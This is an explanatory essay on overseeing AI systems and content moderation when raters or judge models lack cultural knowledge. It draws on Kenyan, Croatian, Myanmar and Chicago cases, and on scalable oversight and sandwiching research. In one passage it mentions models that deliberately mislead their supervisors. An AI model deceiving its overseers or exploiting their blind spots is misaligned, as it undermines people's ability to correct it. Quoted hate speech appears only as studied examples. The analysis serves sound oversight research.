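# Oversight when the overseer lacks the cultural competence to recognize harm

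## Overseers, judges and cultural competence

AI companies depend on overseers to train and check their systems. An overseer is any person or model whose judgment decides whether an output is acceptable. Some harms are visible only to someone who knows a particular community's language, history or customs, and an overseer without that knowledge misses them. This is a small, present-day case of the larger AI safety problem of supervising a system on matters where it knows more than its supervisor.

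A speech in Kenya is an example of such a culturally embedded harm. The Standard reported that in January 2022 the senator Mithika Linturi asked a rally in Eldoret, in Swahili, to get rid of the "madoadoa" among them. The word means spots or blemishes, and an outsider who looked it up would find nothing to worry about. But The Star's *'Blemish or spot'* (2022) traces another use to 1992, as a name for the Kikuyu, Kisii, Luo and other communities who had settled in the Rift Valley after independence. A witness told a commission of inquiry that people routinely used the word against the Kikuyu and said the "spots" should be "uprooted". Violent evictions followed. Someone who knows this history can hear the senator's request as a threat to drive neighbors out of their homes.

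### What overseers do

During training, human overseers, or raters, compare a model's answers and pick the better one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those picks, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Before release, overseers grade the model's answers to safety tests, prompts written to draw out harmful behavior. On social media, moderators decide whether a post stays up. A line about removing the spots could appear in any of these settings, for instance in a campaign speech a user asks a model to draft.

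Language models now do much of this oversight. A judge model is any language model in the overseer's role, including guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar change in testing, where models annotate the test data in place of people.

The reasons are mostly volume and cost. Moderators of Swahili content told Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, that they reviewed hundreds of items a day, and one had a daily target of a thousand. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would rebuild its enforcement around more advanced AI over the next few years. By June language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese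 summary of reporting by the Financial Times, and the change could save the company billions of dollars a year. (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the half as a share of all content review, which is a different quantity.)

Another attraction of AI moderation is that it can cover more languages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the company's new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can interpret regional code words and slang. "Madoadoa" is one such word. But the first example given is a fake sporting-goods website, which can be spotted without knowledge of any community. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relates that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English,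 and take down posts that should stay up. The company replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than people and found 10% more real violations. Both accounts could be true. If the average is taken over all posts, it mostly reflects the languages with the most posts and would barely change if the systems missed every veiled threat in Swahili.

The people whom the models replace did not always understand what they were judging either. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) begins with Bereket Tsegay, who moderated TikTok and spent his days watching videos he did not understand.

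### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

An overseer is weak if they know less about the subject than the system they are reviewing. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would let weak overseers reliably supervise stronger systems. Researchers have not used the term consistently. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

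In the cultural case, raters are short of both attention and knowledge, and paying them for more hours improves only their attention. A rater who has never heard of the evictions is as likely to approve the sentence about spots after an hour's thought as after ten seconds, unless something prompts a search.

Engels and colleagues find that the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. Across a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimate that a chain of progressively stronger overseers succeeds between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the task. Their scale measures general ability, but the gap here is in knowledge of one community, which even a very able overseer can lack.

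Proposed methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge. Such protocols are still mostly confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open problem how to keep oversight reliable when human errors are systemic, as they are when no one in a pool of raters has heard of the "spots".

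Any of these methods is hard to test, because if a system outperforms every available judge, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any tools they like but no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the result, and the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. The researchers hope to develop a method that works on the first attempt, so that it could be trusted where no experts exist.

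Cotra used medical advice as an example, asking whether people who have no clinical training and aren't allowed to consult clinicians or the medical literature could get a language model to give only appropriate advice.

The trial Bowman and colleagues ran was easier than this. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about short stories that they had too little time to read in full. On the exam questions, they averaged 57% correct alone and 75% with a chat model to consult, while the model by itself reached 66% at best. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they didn't have to decide for themselves when a method was good enough to trust, which is the hardest part of the real problem. The researchers also dropped one unusually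 strong participant from each group of five, because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model when working alone.

Two of the trial's findings bear directly on culture. Access to the model raised participants' confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, but even the answers on which their pooled confidence was highest were right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they lacked the background to check them. Participants also found the model more helpful on questions of fact than on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things, and recognizing a threat in a remark about spots requires interpretation. The model in that trial is far behind current ones, so its particular weaknesses may have gone, but participants who lack the background to check a confident answer still face the same problem.

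### The same roles in a cultural setting

The roles apply fairly naturally to culture. The non-expert is an outside rater. The model falls between the rater and the experts, because its training data contain far more text about Kenya than the rater has ever read. The experts are community readers, who have the relevant knowledge from living in the community.

*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) shows the outer two roles in practice. Trained social work students labeled tweets from Chicago neighborhoods with high rates of violence. Residents of those neighborhoods labeled the same tweets, helped correct recurring mistakes along the way and validated the final labels. This is a sensible way to get good labels, but it could not be used in a sandwiching experiment, because the students were learning from the residents, whose absence the experiment has to simulate.

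Overseeing a model across a cultural gap is an imperfect analogy for overseeing a superhuman system, mainly because cultural experts exist and can be consulted. A company that wants to know what "madoadoa" means can hire a person from Eldoret. If a system surpassed all human experts, there would be nobody to hire. Some cultural failures therefore happen because companies haven't hired the right people, and hiring them does little to show how to supervise superhuman systems. Culture is still a good area for experiments because community readers can catch the mistakes.

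The cultural case also mostly lacks deception. Research on scalable oversight partly aims to handle models that deliberately mislead their supervisors, but a model that drafts a speech about removing spots usually isn't trying to deceive anyone. This makes the cultural case easier, so failure there is a bad sign for overseeing deceptive models, while success would be only mildly reassuring.

The model also may not belong in the middle. More than 100 million people speak Swahili, but Elswah classes it as low-resource, meaning it has too little good digital text for developing automated moderation. The available text in such languages often comes from a few sources, such as Wikipedia and religious works. Sheng, the variety of Swahili that young people in Nairobi speak, takes new words from songs, memes and political events. A model could know Kenyan history well and still miss recent slang.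 Whether it knows more than a given rater needs to be checked for each community.

Finally, what counts as harm depends partly on how a community receives it. Unlike a wrong dose of medicine, a coded insult does its damage through listeners who recognize it, and listeners with the same background may disagree. In his apology, which Capital FM (2022) printed, Linturi called the word "madoadoa" "otherwise innocent" and said its inflammatory meaning had not occurred to him as he spoke. He told The Standard that he had meant certain members of parliament who did not deserve re-election. Prosecutors withdrew the case because the police had not found enough evidence of incitement, according to Nairobi News' *Linturi a free man as court close ‘madoadoa’ case*. Nation reported that Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission protested that the case had been "watertight". In a public comment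 to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, TLJT (2025) named the word among the coded terms that had caused violence between groups around the 2022 elections.

Part of this dispute concerned what a court could prove about the speaker's intent, which is separate from what the crowd understood. Even so, all the parties were Kenyan and none needed the word explained. Experts in this field can disagree when they check the same case.

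### Cultural competence and fluency

Cultural competence here is the ability to recognize what a text or image means in a particular community and whom it harms there. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) define a broader concept, cultural intelligence, which also includes producing suitable responses. They divide it into cultural sensing (noticing that a request depends on culture), cultural scoping (working out which culture is relevant) and cultural fluency (answering accurately and appropriately). An overseer depends above all on sensing, because someone who does not suspect that a word is loaded has no reason to look it up.

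Dev and colleagues note that speaking the language does not guarantee any of this. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) criticize evaluations that treat a language as a stand-in for a culture. Their example is a Korean chatbot reply meaning "Good question!", which is grammatical but awkward because it follows English conversational habits.

Elswah's interviews with moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates in Kenya and Tanzania show that moderators can speak the language of a post without knowing enough about the culture to judge it. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to moderate Swahili posts from across East Africa, on the assumption, as one former moderator put it, that "Swahili is just Swahili". But "shoga" can mean a friend in Tanzania and is more likely to mean a gay person in Kenya. Khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, is a cash crop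 in Kenya, but TikTok's moderators had to tag it as a drug in Tanzanian videos. Moderators who were unsure about a Tanzanian post could ask the quality analyst, but the analyst was also Kenyan and would tell them to decide now and discuss it later in training.

Overseers with the same gap in cultural knowledge make the same systematic errors, so collecting or averaging more of their opinions doesn't help. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids this problem by having people from each country review that country's posts. This approach requires more human moderators, and JamiiForums has only about three million users a day.

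### Measuring how well an overseer does

Studies of overseers rely on a handful of standard measures. Suppose that community readers and an overseer separately judge the same 1,000 posts, with these invented results:

| | Readers: harmful | Readers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Overseer: harmless | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 60 posts are missed harms and the 10 are false alarms. Overseer and readers agree on 930 posts, an accuracy of 93%. That sounds respectable, but an overseer who called every post harmless would score 90%. The other measures are harder to satisfy by doing nothing:

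- Recall is the share of harmful posts that the overseer catches, here 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of the overseer's alarms that are correct, here 40 of 50, or 80%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.53 and stays low if either one is low.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce: with these totals chance alone gives 86% agreement, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.
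- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, applies to overseers that give each post a score, and is the probability that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

Oh and colleagues object that accuracy and F1 assume a single correct answer and so penalize legitimate differences between cultures. Kappa avoids this assumption by treating both parties alike, but a high kappa therefore shows only that they agree.

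The overseer's measured recall also depends on who supplies the reference labels. If outside raters with the same blind spot as the overseer had filled in the readers' columns, they would have marked the 60 missed harms as harmless. Recall would then have risen from 40% to 100%, even though the overseer's verdicts were the same.

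## How a reader recognizes a harm, and where an outsider fails

Someone from Eldoret who hears "madoadoa" at a rally probably grasps the threat at once but might struggle to explain how. Recognizing it requires several kinds of knowledge, and an overseer who lacks any one of them may call the speech harmless. Recognition involves roughly six steps: decoding the words, identifying who or what they refer to, knowing their associations, noticing what is absent, judging the likely effect on the people concerned, and matching the result to a written rule.

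### The six steps

Machine translation can hide a post's meaning before a moderator reads it. In August 2017 a Facebook user wrote in Burmese, "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", using a slur for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* reported that Facebook's translation feature rendered this as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but anyone who relied on the translation would have seen no reason to remove the post.

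Other posts are easy to read but never name their target. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* describes a video from Brazil in which two film characters, labeled Barcelona and Real Madrid, argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the screen mentions boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the caption is a monkey emoji. The viewer must infer that the monkey stands for Black players. Meta kept the post up, and the Board overturned that decision in *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026).

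A reader can also understand a post's words and know whom it targets, but miss a second meaning. The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* concerns a 2023 picture of a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with the words "Curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". Language experts told the Board that the first phrase puns on hanging curtains and suicide by hanging, and that the second can mean getting rid of unwanted people. Three human reviews found no violation, although the user's profile read "I am a transphobe."

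Absences are harder to spot because there is nothing on the screen to look up. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* gives the example of a picture of a neo-Nazi rally with the caption "wow". The caption doesn't condemn the rally, but whether that amounts to approval depends on who the poster is and what their audience expects. When Meta can't tell, it leaves the post up. Moderators may also see too little of a post to know what is missing. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public tracker, the Board asked the company in 2025 to show moderators every image in a multiple-image post, even when only one was sent for review. In June 2026 Meta was still assessing whether it could.

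Judging a post's effect means asking what it does to the people it is about. Users reported the Polish picture 12 times, and Meta's automated systems closed 10 of the reports without human review, partly because the post scored low on severity and number of views. It had fewer than 50 reactions, most supportive, and the most common was a laughing face. The Board gave more weight to the high risk of suicide among transgender people and the hostility they faced in Poland.

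A moderator who recognizes the harm may still have to leave the post up. Meta told the Board that its moderators' decisions on the Polish picture were consistent with a strict application of its internal guidelines. The Board asked Meta to change the guidelines so that a flag can represent a group of people even if no human figure appears.

In each of these cases, the recorded verdict was "no violation." The verdict alone doesn't show which step went wrong, and the most natural guess is sometimes mistaken.

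### The Knin cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) describes an edited version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon, posted in December 2021 by a Facebook page calling itself a news portal for Croatia. Rats and people share the city of Knin until the rats decide that they want a "pure rat country" and start persecuting their neighbors. A piper arrives from the village of Čavoglave with a magic flute. The rats sing their favorite song, follow him out of the city and disappear in a "magical tractor", and everyone else lives happily ever after.

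A viewer who knows only the fairy tale would find this odd but innocent. The film is really about the war that followed Croatia's declaration of independence from Yugoslavia in 1991. Croatia's Serb minority opposed independence and set up a breakaway state with Knin as its capital, and many Croats lost their homes there. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians.

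The Board identified four main clues:

| In the film | What it means to someone who knows Operation Storm |
|---|---|
| The sign at the city gate reads "Knin" instead of "Hamelin" | The capital of the breakaway Serb state, which Croatian forces retook in 1995 |
| The piper comes from Čavoglave | The home village of the singer of Thompson, a Croatian band known for the anti-Serb wartime song "Bojna Čavoglave" |
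| The rats' favorite song | A song commemorating Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serb forces in the Second World War |
| The tractor | Some Serbs fled on tractors in 1995, and people now use tractors to humiliate and threaten Serbs |

Anyone who speaks Croatian can easily understand the words. Most of the difficulty lies in the references and associations, and no single clue is enough to recognize the harm. A tractor has no special meaning in most cartoons, but a tractor leaving Knin, full of rats that have just sung about a Serb commander, points to one group and one event.

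The film's main omission is force. The rats leave because a flute enchants them, while the Serbs of Knin fled from an army. Meta gave this too little weight, even after accepting that the rats represented Serbs. When the Board asked whether the film also broke the company's rule against threats, Meta said it did not, because expulsion without violence is not a violent threat. The Board disagreed, reasoning that forcing people out of their homes is an act of violence and that the tractor is a reminder of how the Serbs were forced out.

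The Board did not expect the film to cause imminent harm, but thought it could help create a climate in which people felt justified in attacking the small Serb minority that remained in the area. Some commenters were also worried. One wrote "Hate is a disease", and another asked how much damage such posts did to Croats living in Serbia.

The last step should have been straightforward, because Meta's hate speech rule banned comparing ethnic groups to animals that people regard as inferior, and Meta's internal guidance specifically mentioned vermin.

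The film nevertheless stayed up for almost two months and drew more than 380,000 views. Users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. According to the Board's summary, about 40 moderators found no violation, but Meta's own figure counted human decisions, so there may have been fewer moderators. Once enough moderators had cleared the film, an automated system began rejecting new reports without further human review, which made the error harder to correct.

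### Not seeing a harm and not being allowed to act on it

According to Meta, the moderators all spoke Croatian, and the Board inferred that they had read the rule as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. If the Board is right, the moderators could have understood the film and still concluded that they had to leave it alone.

Good evidence supports the Board's view. Meta instructed moderators to apply the letter of the rule and not to evaluate intent. When the Board took up the case in January 2022, Meta's own policy team removed the film for violating the spirit of the rule but not its letter, because it assumed the letter did not cover groups identified only by implication. The team had clearly understood who the rats were. Meta later told the Board that the letter of the rule had covered the film all along.

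The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Speaking a language does not guarantee knowledge of the relevant history, as the Kenyan moderators of Tanzanian posts showed. The Board also argued that the reports and comments proved the meaning was clear to viewers, but 397 reports amount to about one for every thousand views. They show that some people understood the film, not that a typical Croatian speaker would. Meta also told moderators to escalate posts to a specialized team whenever they were in doubt. If many of them had recognized an attack on Serbs that the rule seemed to allow, one might expect at least one to have escalated it, but none did. The decision doesn't include any moderator's own explanation.

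The Board is probably right about most of the reviewers. The Croatian speakers who reviewed the film are much more likely to have all followed the same instruction than to have all missed such well-known events. That would still be a systematic error, but one caused by a shared rule rather than a shared gap in knowledge.

Asking each moderator who the rats are before asking whether the film breaks the rule could separate the two explanations. A moderator who answers "Serbs" but says the film doesn't break the rule understands the film and needs a different rule. One who sees only rats needs to learn the history, and a broader rule would not help. Measures such as recall count both as missed harms because they use only the final verdict. The same problem arises when a company gives a judge model a written policy and records only whether the model answers "safe" or "unsafe".

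### What Meta changed

The Board especially criticized the lack of escalation, which it called "a systemic breakdown". Meta wanted moderators to escalate "trending" content but gave them no clear threshold, and the automated rejection of reports may have hidden how much attention the film was getting. The Board recommended that Meta clarify its public hate speech rule and its guidance to moderators to prohibit even implicit references to a protected group when people would reasonably understand them.

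Meta agreed only in part. It said it would remove implicit hate speech if someone escalated the post and the company could reasonably understand the user's intent. Ordinary moderators would continue to apply the rule as written. Meta explained that it has to review an enormous number of posts consistently and that many implicit posts are ambiguous. Its example was a meme that paired Hitler among German children with Angela Merkel among Syrian refugees, under the caption "Germany then vs. Germany now". The meme could be an attack on refugees or a criticism of such attacks. The concern is reasonable, since moderators with more freedom to interpret posts would also raise more false alarms. But Meta would probably still have missed the Knin film under this policy, because nobody escalated it.

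Meta (2023) reported in February that it had added a passage to the introduction of its Community Standards, the public rules for its platforms. It explained there that it may remove ambiguous content if additional context allows it to reasonably interpret the content as a violation. Meta then marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a change to moderators' internal guidance, but Meta did not mention one in the progress report.

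The Board repeated the recommendation in a later case about a cartoon and described Meta's implementation as partial, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024), a summary from Columbia University. It did so again after Meta wrongly left up three posts containing stereotypes of Black Americans, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Negative stereotypes of African Americans* (2024). In June 2026, Meta's tracker listed the Knin recommendation as both "Complete" and "In progress".

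Escalation does not guarantee recognition either. In 2025 the Board found that Meta had misinterpreted a possible veiled threat even after escalation, and asked for a yearly check on how often the company misses threats against human rights defenders. Meta has also become more dependent on user reports. The Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze Coded Language and Racial Discrimination via Emojis* notes that in January 2025 the company said it would focus automated detection on illegal and high-severity violations and rely on user reports for less severe ones. Community readers can use these reports to tell the company what they have noticed, but in the Knin case hundreds of reports had no effect.

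### Myanmar before 2018

In Myanmar the main problem was simply that Facebook had hardly any moderators who could read the posts. In 2014 it had one moderator who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to Reuters. A second started in early 2015, and by the end of that year there were about four for 7.3 million active users. An outsourced team in Manila also reviewed posts from Myanmar, but at first nobody on it spoke Burmese. One person who worked there said that when a hate speech case was in a language the team did not understand, they would say so and leave Facebook to deal with it.

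These moderators at least knew that they could not judge the post. A person who understands each word of a sentence about removing "spots" has no such sign that they can't judge it.

Facebook's software had trouble with the text too. Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese characters that is incompatible with Unicode, the international standard. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, a statement on behalf of the company, Warofka (2018) acknowledged that this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically.

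Much of the hate speech that stayed up on Facebook was explicit. In August 2018 Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims, some six years old. The material called Muslims dogs and maggots and urged people to shoot or exterminate them. Facebook's rules already banned violent speech against ethnic groups and comparisons with animals. Any moderator who could read these posts should have been able to match them to a rule.

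BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) supports this diagnosis. BSR, a nonprofit, consulted about 60 people affected by or familiar with Facebook's role in Myanmar, and found that they were mainly concerned about the enforcement of Facebook's rules, which one person called "mostly fine". Facebook paid for the assessment, though BSR had editorial control. BSR cautioned that the relationship between posts and offline violence was not fully understood. By August 2018, when Facebook conceded that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" (Laursen, 2018), about 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country.

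The company then hired quickly. It reported 60 Myanmar-language experts in August, and Warofka put the number at 99 native speakers in November, or about one for every 200,000 of the country's roughly 20 million users. Warofka also reported that in the third quarter of 2018, Facebook found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before users reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. Detection improved, but these percentages are a poor measure of recall because they leave out posts that nobody found or reported.

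Training, time pressure and company policy added to the language problem. Former moderators told Reuters that they were trained to err on the side of leaving posts up, and that they sometimes had only a few seconds to decide. Until July 2018, Facebook generally made false rumors less prominent instead of deleting them, even when the rumors might contribute to violence, so a moderator who recognized a dangerous rumor had limited power to act.

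Reviewers also need more than fluency in the language. BSR found broad agreement that Facebook needed Burmese staff who understood the country's politics, conflicts, religions and ethnic groups. It also relayed the view that Facebook should hire people from different backgrounds to avoid bias, which matters when moderators may belong to one side of the conflict they are judging. Hiring was the right place to start in Myanmar, but it would probably have done little for the Knin film, because Meta already had Croatian speakers reviewing it and new recruits would have worked under the same instructions.

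## Human raters from outside the community

The Knin and Myanmar cases don't show how much moderators missed through ignorance alone, because rules and staffing also affected what they caught, and nobody had community readers judge the same posts for comparison. The Chicago gang violence project came much closer to showing this by having students and residents label the same tweets. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) kept the two groups' labels separate and examined where they differed.

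### Two residents and two students

The researchers wanted to build software that detects signs of coming violence in young people's posts. They collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users connected to one Chicago teenager, a self-identified gang member who died in 2014. Four people labeled every tweet for aggression, loss (such as grief for a dead friend) and substance use.

Two of the four were community readers, an African American man in his early twenties and an African American woman in her late twenties who did outreach for a local violence prevention organization. The researchers taught them to use the software but didn't define the three labels, because they wanted to learn how people from the area understood them. On average, the pair finished the whole set within 48 hours.

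The other two were social work students in their early twenties, one African American and one White. Both had worked with young people of color. Their training began with the area's geography and its history of gang rivalries and violence. They then spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users through their profiles, photos and videos. In the second week they labeled 100 practice posts, and an experienced annotator checked the results for serious mistakes. They also learned to analyze each tweet by writing down a first impression, then examining the author, the author's contacts and the local context before choosing a label.

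These students had far more preparation than the Myanmar moderators, who had only a few seconds per post. If the students missed a lot, ordinary outside raters probably miss more.

### How much aggression the students missed

The four raters marked the following shares of the tweets:

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
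| Community reader 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community reader 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The students did well on loss. Their combined labels had a correlation of 0.84 with the community readers' labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two community readers had a correlation of only 0.66 with each other. Results for substance use were similar, with a correlation of 0.78 between the groups.

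On aggression the groups disagreed about 19.0% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases only the community side had seen aggression. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the full comparison. They fit a rule in which a group counts as having marked a tweet if either member did, and they give roughly these numbers:

| | Community readers: aggression | Community readers: none | Total |
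|---|---|---|---|
| Students: aggression | 105 | 20 | 125 |
| Students: none | 330 | 1,395 | 1,725 |
| Total | 435 | 1,415 | 1,850 |

With the community readers as the reference, the students' precision was 84% but their recall was only 24%. When the students saw aggression, a community reader usually agreed. But the students missed about three-quarters of the aggression that community readers saw, even though one student's vote was enough to count as seeing it.

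### Hand signs

Most of the missed aggression involved hand gestures. These appeared in 572 of the images, a little under a third. The groups disagreed about aggression in 42% of those tweets, compared with about 9% of the rest.

In interviews, the community readers said they could link gestures to particular gangs and knew what each one meant. "Throwing up" a gang's sign signals affiliation with it, while "throwing down" the sign signals disrespect. A viewer who doesn't know the signs sees a young man posing for a photograph. The students evidently saw the pictures in much this way, since a gesture did not make either of them significantly more likely to mark the tweet as aggressive.

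The interviews turned up other clues the students could easily have missed. One of the two community readers recognized a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home, and so labeled the picture as loss. Both recognized a set of drawn faces as well-known local rappers who had been killed. In terms of the six steps, the students could decode these images but didn't know whom they referred to or what people associated with them.

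An earlier study from the same project shows how much interpretation can depend on such knowledge. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired two young men who had left gangs to interpret 185 tweets. One tweet contained the phrase "Jay Smokin", which an outsider would take as a remark about marijuana. Jay was a member of a rival gang whom the tweet's author had allegedly killed, and naming the drug after him insulted his gang and boasted about his death. Another tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing and could have led an outsider to raise a false alarm, but the two men recognized it as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk.

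The young men did not think of what they knew as expertise, and at first they often left out vital points because they couldn't tell which ones were common knowledge. The researchers got around this by having them label tweets alongside people who were unfamiliar with gang life. A company that only asks a community reader to write down what its raters should look for may have the same problem.

Outsiders can learn some of it, though. Once the two men had explained that "clap" means to shoot and "lacking" means being caught off guard, a student worked out that an unfamiliar tweet, written partly in emojis, was a warning never to go out without a gun. But conflicts between gangs change constantly, and Frey and colleagues found that the students kept needing new explanations.

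### Why the students' agreement was misleading

The two students disagreed about aggression on just 5.7% of the tweets, so a manager who had only their labels would have had little reason to worry. The community readers disagreed on 13.4%, which makes the students look more reliable by this measure.

The students mostly agreed because they rarely marked a tweet as aggressive. Two raters who mark 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets at random will agree about 93% of the time, and the students agreed about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.23 for the students and 0.53 for the community readers. Both students marked the same tweet as aggressive only about 20 times in the whole set, compared with about 190 times for the community readers.

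Two students who don't recognize a gang sign in a picture will agree that the picture is harmless, so a high kappa would not have shown that the labels were correct either.

The students' disagreements also did little to show what they were missing. More than half were about the 164 tweets that showed a handgun, and the students disagreed on 37% of those. A gun is easy to see, so the only question is whether it makes the tweet aggressive. The students disagreed much less about hand gestures. Reviewing disputed tweets is a common way to improve labeling instructions, but here it would have led a supervisor to write a better rule about guns without learning anything about hand gestures.

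Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert raters, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, would probably not have revealed the problem, because ten more students with the same training would mostly have left the same tweets unmarked. A majority vote would then have made the mistake look well supported. Some labeling systems also give less weight to raters who often disagree with the majority, so in a pool made up mostly of students, they could have treated the two community readers as unreliable.

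### When outsiders see too much

The students may also have made the opposite kind of error. A joint was visible in 185 of the images. The groups disagreed about substance use in 25% of those tweets, compared with 6.2% overall, and the students had applied the label in about 95% of these disagreements.

The students may have been right about some tweets, since a joint in a photograph is fairly good evidence of substance use in the literal sense. The community readers, who had no definition to follow, may have reserved the label for tweets that were mainly about drugs. Other cases look more like misreadings. The students were sometimes confused by "asl", which these users wrote for "as hell". One student treated a Styrofoam cup as enough to label a tweet as showing lean, a drink made with codeine cough syrup, but the other did not.

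These errors make the students' problem harder to fix. If the students had only been too cautious, their supervisor could have told them to mark more tweets. But telling them to use every label more often would have produced more disputes about joints, and it would not have taught them which hand signs were insults.

False alarms can do serious damage in this setting. Patton and colleagues cite a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. Partly for this reason, the Chicago project shares its data with violence prevention organizations but not with the police.

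### Predicting where the groups will disagree

Community readers' time is scarce, so it would help to know which posts they need to see. Patton and colleagues trained a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to predict whether the students and the community readers would disagree about any of the three labels. The model used nine features of each image, such as whether it showed a handgun, a hand gesture or money.

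After training on 50 tweets, the model reached an F1 of about 0.55 on the rest, compared with about 0.25 for flagging tweets at random in the right proportion. Adding the tweets' words as features made the predictions worse, because the model learned accidental patterns in the small sample.

The researchers suggest using such a model to choose posts for community members to label, then using those labels to train other raters. This seems promising, but it depends on knowledge people have already supplied. People had tagged the nine features by hand, and these happened to include the hand gesture. The model also had to be trained on community readers' labels. It could not have found the prison card, because nobody had listed prison cards as a feature and they are too rare to form a detectable statistical pattern.

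### How far to trust the comparison

Two people per group is a very small sample. The second community reader marked 50% more tweets than the first, so a different pair could easily have changed the students' recall. The researchers also had no independent ground truth, since they did not establish what the people who wrote the tweets had meant or whether violence followed. The community readers admitted that they had sometimes clicked the wrong label, perhaps because they worked so quickly.

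The community readers also had more to lose by overlooking a real threat, because someone they knew might die, whereas a student would suffer a minor inconvenience. The students may have been reluctant to call young Black people aggressive for fear of reinforcing a stereotype. Either motive could lead people who understood the tweets equally well to make different numbers of marks.

I doubt that motives explain most of the gap, because about two-thirds of the disagreements over aggression were about tweets with a hand gesture. A general readiness to see danger should have spread the disagreements more evenly across tweets. But the community readers also disagreed with each other more often over gestures, in 29% of those tweets, so people who knew the signs did not always agree on whether a picture was aggressive.

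### Comparisons in other communities

In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested two graduate students in South Korea, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, on 16 Korean online comments translated into English. Korean annotators had already labeled the comments as offensive or not. The researchers chose comments that depended on Korean culture and let the students use an English dictionary but not a search engine.

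Each student got 9 of the 16 right, or 56%. One gave 2 wrong answers and the other gave 4, and both chose a third option, "I don't know", for the rest. That option makes the study more informative than its size suggests, because it separates the gaps in their knowledge that the students noticed from those they didn't.

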